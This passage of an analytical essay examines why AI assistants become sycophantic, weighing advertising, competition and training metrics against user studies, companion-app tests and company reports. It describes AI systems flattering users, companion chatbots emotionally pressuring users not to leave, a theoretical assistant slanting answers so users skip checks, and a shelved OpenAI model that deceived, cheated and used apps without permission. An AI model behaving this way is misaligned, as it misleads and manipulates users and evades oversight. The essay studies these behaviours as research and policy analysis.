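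Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made both comparisons in one study. They used four versions of one model: an ordinary one, one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one instructed to flatter mildly and one to flatter heavily. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the heavily flattering one 9%.

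Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The heavily flattering version scored about the same as the ordinary one after statistical adjustments, 0.03 points higher for respect and 0.12 points lower for satisfaction. With only about 50 people using each version, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, so people might have been reacting to its tone rather than to being contradicted.

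How much flattery users welcome also seems to depend on the subject. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed 1,003 people AI replies, ranging from critical to effusive, about conflicts at work or in private life. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the praise became strong. The fall was smaller in some conflicts about personal relationships, where participants found the most effusive replies warmer than the less effusive sycophantic ones.

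People don't seem to tire of flattery quickly, at least with personal advice, so repeated use doesn't seem to explain the difference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 conversations over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than those with a neutral one, and the gap grew over time. In a separate test, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

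So the preference Cheng and colleagues found does not depend on the alternative being disapproval. But Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot was unusual, because a second step removed any validating language from its replies. Their study did not include an ordinary chatbot, so it does not show that people want more affirmation than existing products provide.

Participants in these studies had little at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann implemented the chatbot choices of only 1% of participants, and each choice affected a single short conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues paid people a bonus for completing all 12 conversations, so similar numbers finished regardless of which chatbot they had. AI companies could easily run a better test by randomly varying how much their chatbots flatter real users and measuring who comes back without being paid.

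### Wanting some validation and no more

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the economists' term for the amount of something beyond which a person wants no more. A hypothetical formula shows how this could reconcile the experiments. Let *s* be the percentage of an assistant's points that support the user, and suppose that users rate the assistant

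7 − ((*s* − 60)/20)²

An assistant with *s* at 20, which mostly disagrees, gets a rating of 3. One with *s* at 60 gets 7, and one with *s* at 80 gets 6. An experiment comparing the first two would find that people reward sycophancy, while one comparing the last two would find that people penalize it slightly.

If users' tastes look like this, competition moves both blunt and effusive assistants toward 60. This is less alarming than a race in which each company has to flatter more than the last, but the level users like best may still be bad for them. The affirming chatbot that made people less willing to apologize was about as sycophantic as ordinary products. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions at the end than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If a company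 lowered *s* to 40 for its users' benefit, its rating would fall to 6, and it could lose users to a rival that stayed at 60.

An average bliss point also hides differences between kinds of flattery and between people. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates excitement, which is associated with favorable opinions of an AI, from obsequiousness, which is not. A company could therefore remove the fawning users complain about and keep the enthusiasm they like. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana studied discussions on the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit (*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, 2026). Many users found the praise irritating and just wanted an answer, but some who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought affirmation. An assistant that adapts to each person could give both groups what they want, so the average user's dislike of extra flattery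 would not protect the people most drawn to it.

### What companies supply

To see whether companies are making their models more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, two for each task with opposite leanings, to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, every model gave more points in favor of the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. There has also been no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. The estimated change, a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, is indistinguishable from zero.

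This is fairly good evidence against a race toward more flattery, since companies could make their models more sycophantic and have not done so. But it covers only first replies to short questions about the 30 tasks, so models could have become more flattering in long conversations or about personal matters. The flat trend also doesn't prove that users are satisfied with the current level. They might want more flattery while companies hold it down because of incidents like the one in April 2025.

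Yu and Rau's comparison of ten models in 20 real conflicts suggests that companies have some freedom to choose how sycophantic their models are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the least sycophantic replies, and GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 gave the most. If competition left only one profitable level of sycophancy, the models should be more alike. The models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work conflicts, and people also seem to tolerate sycophancy best in personal conflicts. The models themselves scored the replies, and some scored more strictly than others, so the overall ranking is more reliable than any single score.

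### Romance, claims of sentience and longer conversations

An assistant might also keep people talking by acting as a friend or lover. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as expressions of romantic interest, and used another model to label the messages. On a sample that people also labeled, the model's labels matched the majority's 78% of the time.

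They then estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after each kind of message. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient.

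Chatbots' declarations of love could be a result of long conversations rather than their cause. Someone who has already spent hours talking to a chatbot may be more likely to become intimate with it. Loneliness could also lead a person both to talk for longer and to bring up romance, even if the chatbot's reply made no difference.

The method makes this hard to determine. It controls for a message's relative position in the conversation, but the halfway point leaves ten messages in a 20-message conversation and 100 in a 200-message one. Any kind of message that is more common in long conversations will therefore seem to predict a long remainder, even if it has no effect on what follows. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could "promote or result from" excessive use and call for research on causes.

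An experiment could vary how a chatbot responds when a user expresses affection and measure how long the person stays. Naveed and Fain ran a similar experiment on sycophancy and found no effect on the number of exchanges. But their participants were discussing public policy or getting feedback on an email, and the policy conversations were capped at seven turns, so the result is weak evidence about people who are attached to a chatbot.

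The 19 people are also an unusual group, since the researchers looked for users who had come to harm. Their logs document severe cases but can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause them. If romantic replies do prolong conversations, companion apps would have the strongest incentive to produce them, because conversation is what they sell.

### Flattery as a way to avoid being checked

A company might also have a reason to make its assistant sycophantic even if users don't value agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show how this could happen in a theoretical model. (This is Xiaoyu Cheng of Florida State University, not Myra Cheng, who led the *Science* study.) In the model, the company competes for users who choose the assistant they think is best, so it wants only to look as reliable on the user's topic as it does in the areas it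 advertises, such as mathematics. It earns nothing from ads, longer conversations or agreement.

In the model, the user expects some answer, and the assistant combines that expectation with its own evidence:

honest answer = user's expectation + *β* × (evidence − user's expectation)

The weight *β* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the evidence is more reliable. Suppose a shop owner expects flat sales next year, and the evidence points to growth of 10%. If the assistant's *β* were 0.97, as advertised, it would predict 9.7%. But its actual *β* on this topic is 0.3, so its honest prediction is 3%.

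An accurate assistant gives bolder answers because it has less reason to stay close to what the user already thinks. An inaccurate assistant can therefore look more accurate by exaggerating if nobody checks its answers. In the example, the company then does best if the assistant stretches every answer by a factor of 1.8, which makes its prediction 5.4%. If the shop owner checks a random quarter of all answers, exaggerating is riskier and the company's best prediction falls to 3.6%. Even if the owner checks every answer, the company's best prediction is 3.2%, slightly above the honest one.

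The result changes if people check surprising answers more often. Checks are bad for an inaccurate assistant even when it is honest. If the shop owner's own expectation is typically off by ten percentage points, the advertised assistant is typically off by about 1.7 points and the real one by 8.4, so a check is likely to expose the difference. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers toward what the user already believes, and the owner hears a figure below 3%.

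Cheng and Reshidi calculate the assistant's best policy when the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. About 85% of the assistant's answers are then sycophantic, meaning closer to the user's expectation than the honest answer would be. The rest are exaggerated. In those cases the evidence is so surprising that toning the answer down slightly would hardly reduce the chance of a check, so looking bold matters more than avoiding one.

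The model also predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. It mostly disappears where the assistant is almost as accurate as advertised, because there is little shortfall to hide. It also mostly disappears where the assistant knows almost nothing. Honest answers would then nearly always repeat the user's own view, revealing that the assistant is less accurate than advertised, so it exaggerates instead. If users check surprising answers more often, raising the advertised accuracy makes sycophancy more common, because each check becomes more damaging. A company that publicizes superb results in mathematics could therefore have more reason to make its assistant sycophantic about tax or law.

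This competitive pressure differs from the one in the experiments. It can arise even if users don't enjoy agreement, as long as they are less suspicious of it and the company worries about losing them to an assistant that seems more reliable. A monopolist with nothing to lose from a poor reputation would not have the same motive.

Nobody has shown that an AI company behaves this way. The model assumes that the company can choose how much its assistant slants answers, and that users know this policy but not whether it applies to a particular answer. It also takes users' checking habits as given. Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study did the opposite of what the model assumes and compared ChatGPT's answers with other sources because it agreed with them too readily. If enough people did that, agreement would no longer be a safe way to avoid checks.

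The theory implies that removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove the whole incentive. Persuading people to check every answer equally often would not do so either, because the assistant would then exaggerate instead. Publishing separate accuracy figures for each subject would probably help more, because a company that admits its assistant is weak on tax has less to lose when someone checks a tax answer.

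## What each explanation predicts for AI assistants

Advertising, competition and metrics could each make an assistant sycophantic, but probably in different products and at different times. The predictions below also cover pressure on users to keep talking, which is a separate fault because an assistant can flatter people without trying to prolong the conversation.

| If the main cause is | Versions with and without ads | Over time | Across products |
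|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Worse with ads | Worse after ads arrive | Worst where longer conversations show more ads |
| Competition | Little difference | Worse after a rival gains users | Worst where users can switch easily |
| Metrics | Little difference | Worse after a company gives approval or return rates more weight | Worst where nobody can check the answer, mildest in work such as coding |

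ChatGPT is a poor test of the first row because its advertisers mostly pay for clicks and purchases, so the ads give OpenAI little reason to make ChatGPT flatter someone about a poem.

The second row assumes that users reward flattery. If they prefer a more honest assistant, a rival's success should make companies flatter less.

Coding matters for the third row because a developer can reward a model when its code passes tests, without asking whether anyone liked the answer. The model may still learn to pass the tests without doing the job, so this training could replace flattery with cheating. Flattery could also return if a company trains its coding tool on which suggestions programmers accept.

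### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these chatbots do when users try to leave. In three sets of chat logs, users said goodbye in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones.

The researchers started 200 new conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye message. Two researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

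| App | Ads | Paid extras | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. The three with ads averaged higher (43%) than the two without (29%), as the advertising explanation predicts. But Chai has ads and the lowest rate of the five, and a gap between such small groups could easily be chance. Replika and Character.ai also show that an app can press people to stay without earning anything from advertisers.

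Flourish is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It had no ads or paid extras, but its purpose was also different, so we can't tell from its result of zero which of these mattered.

Some of the variation may come from the characters. The researchers chose from popular ones on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users have created millions of characters on Character.ai. If someone created a jealous boyfriend character because they wanted one, a line about him grabbing the user's arm is part of the fiction.

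De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply varied at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
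|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Curiosity: "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

The curiosity line kept people longest without making them significantly more likely to want to quit. It worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. It kept people by making them curious, while some of the other lines got replies by making people angry. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use for any of the lines. In about 75% of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave.

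A company that measured only messages sent would count those conversations as successes, which seems to support the metrics explanation. The apps' choice of lines fits it less well. An app that had tested its goodbyes for both longer chats and fewer departures would have chosen the curiosity line almost every time, but that line made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. The two kinds most likely to drive people away made up about a third.

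This suggests that the companies had not tuned their goodbyes very carefully. The clinginess may have come from the characters' instructions, or from training that rewarded long conversations in general. De Freitas and colleagues leave open how it arose and whether designers knew how common it was.

Ads would probably not cover the cost of the extra conversation. The curiosity line kept people 82 seconds longer than the neutral one, which is worth about half a cent at Facebook's 2022 ad rate. But they also sent 3.4 more messages, which would cost about 1 cent to answer at the 0.3 cents per reply assumed earlier for free users. Companion apps may have cheaper models or earn more from ads. If they don't, the tactic makes sense only if it brings people back or sells them upgrades, and a subscription app has the same reason to use it.

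### Flattery by subject

Claude has no ads, but Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows that it still flatters people in some conversations. The company examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, in 25% of those about relationships, and in 38% of those about spirituality.

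In a typical case, the assistant agreed that the other person in a dispute was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

The pattern partly fits the metrics explanation. Nobody can easily check an interpretation of a spiritual experience or a friend's text message, so raters have little to judge an answer by except whether it pleases them. But career advice can also take years to prove wrong, and the overall rate was still low. The grader may also have exaggerated the difference, because it scored answers on willingness to push back, and an assistant that is merely respectful about someone's faith could look sycophantic.

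Anthropic points to pushback from users as another cause. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. But pushback can't explain much of the gap between subjects. If it raises the chance of sycophancy by nine percentage points, six more conversations with pushback per hundred would add only about half a point to the rate for relationships. Hearing one side of an emotional story probably matters more.

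Anthropic then used these patterns of pushback to write invented relationship problems for training. Claude answered each one twice, and another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's constitution for the model. The reward depended on a written standard rather than on whether a user was pleased.

Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The conversations came from people who had used Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-4o for similar ratings in April 2025, but Anthropic used the buttons here to find conversations where Claude had gone wrong.

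Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic acknowledges that many things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. It also relied on Claude to grade Claude. But Anthropic did not start or stop selling ads between the two versions, and it still had strong rivals. A company can apparently reduce flattery considerably without changing whether it sells ads or how much competition it faces.

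### Comparing paid versions and rivals

In August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. This put the more validating model in the paid version, the opposite of what the advertising explanation predicts. But ChatGPT had no ads yet, so the episode shows only that subscribers can want flattery and that a company will sell it to them.

The arrival of ads in 2026 allows a better test. Someone could send the same personal questions to the free version and to Plus, before and after ads reached a country. Suppose the share of flattering replies rose from 10% to 14% in the free version and from 8% to 11% in Plus. Something that affected both versions would explain most of the increase, and ads could explain about one percentage point. But if OpenAI trains one model for everyone, an advertising motive would change subscribers' answers too, and that effect would not show up in this comparison.

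A shortage of computing power also weakens the motive to prolong conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company turning away customers at that price has little to gain from encouraging idle chat.

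The evidence on competition is mixed. The competition explanation fits OpenAI's move back toward a warmer ChatGPT in October 2025, which came while the company was warning staff about rivals. But sycophancy across the industry has not risen since 2024, even though the companies have been competing hard for users.

Companion apps don't settle the question either. Their most devoted users can't easily switch, because another app doesn't have the same companion. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users described something like grief. If competition did the most harm where switching was easy, these apps should be relatively safe. But the goodbye study used new accounts or fresh conversations, and a company might compete hardest for people who aren't yet attached.

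Comparing coding with personal advice could test the metrics explanation more sharply. A researcher could give one model flawed plans for writing a program and for confronting a relative, then count how often it objected to each. Using a single model would hold its maker's revenue and rivals constant. The metrics explanation predicts more objections to the program plan, especially if the model's training rewarded working code.

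### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, despite competition from other companies. The model was due to launch in October, but OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

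Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came the day before OpenAI's DevDay event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had overridden its testers' doubts in April 2025, but this time it acted on a bad safety result despite the risk of losing customers.

But canceling GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI kept the same underlying model for future versions, and GPT-6.2 was out by early December. A company whose best product was a year old would have found it much harder to wait. Jackson also points out that investors were already reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could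 have been expensive too.

The episode shows that a company can resist pressure from rivals for at least a short time. But a business will be angry if software lies about its work or uses an app without permission, whereas users may like flattery. The episode would be better evidence about sycophancy if OpenAI had held back a model for agreeing with users too much, even though they loved it.

### Matching remedies to causes

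If ads are the cause, the obvious remedy is to limit them. Ji and colleagues note that in 2026 US Senator Edward Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The ban could protect teenagers from targeted or misleading ads, but it would leave Replika and Character.ai with the same reasons to keep users talking, since neither had ads when the researchers tested them.

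A limit on the number of ads in each conversation could backfire by giving the company more reason to seek extra conversations. In Ji and colleagues' model, cheaper computing can lead a platform to show fewer ads while its advertising revenue rises, because better answers make each remaining ad more valuable. A fall in the number of ads therefore doesn't mean that advertising matters less to the company.

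If weak competition is the problem, regulators could make switching easier, for instance by letting people take their chat history and saved preferences to another assistant. The effect would depend on what users want, because this would help people who are tired of flattery, but equally people who would leave an honest assistant for one that always agrees with them.

Shared standards suit the opposite problem, where a company wants to flatter less but fears losing users to a rival that keeps flattering them. AI companies have begun to discuss such agreements for other risks. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. That proposal is about keeping people in control of superintelligence, but a standard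 for sycophancy would be much easier to write. Companies could all run the same test conversations and publish the results by subject, as Anthropic has done for its own model.

If the metrics explanation is right, rules should cover training and launches. A ban on rewarding models for thumbs-ups would be simple, but would also discard useful complaints, and a company could switch to another signal that tracks approval just as closely. Tests of the model's behavior are harder to evade. Outsiders ran the goodbye test on six apps without any company's internal data, so a regulator could repeat it every few months.

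One test before launch isn't enough, because a company can change an assistant's behavior overnight by editing its instructions, without retraining it. Simon Willison, a programmer, compared ChatGPT's instructions before and after OpenAI's first fix in April 2025 and found that OpenAI had added a line to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A company could just as easily remove that line a month after passing a test, so tests would have to cover changes to the instructions as well as new models.

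Existing laws mostly target particular behavior, whatever caused it. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye fit the FTC's description of dark patterns (designs that subvert or impair consumers' autonomy) and the kind of manipulation the EU's AI Act covers. Both apply to apps with or without ads. But the AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which would be hard to show for a reply that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half.

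California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, deals specifically with companion chatbots. At least every three hours, the chatbots must remind users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The three-hour reminder doesn't address chatbot messages that beg a user to stay after ten minutes. An earlier draft fit the metrics explanation better because it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.
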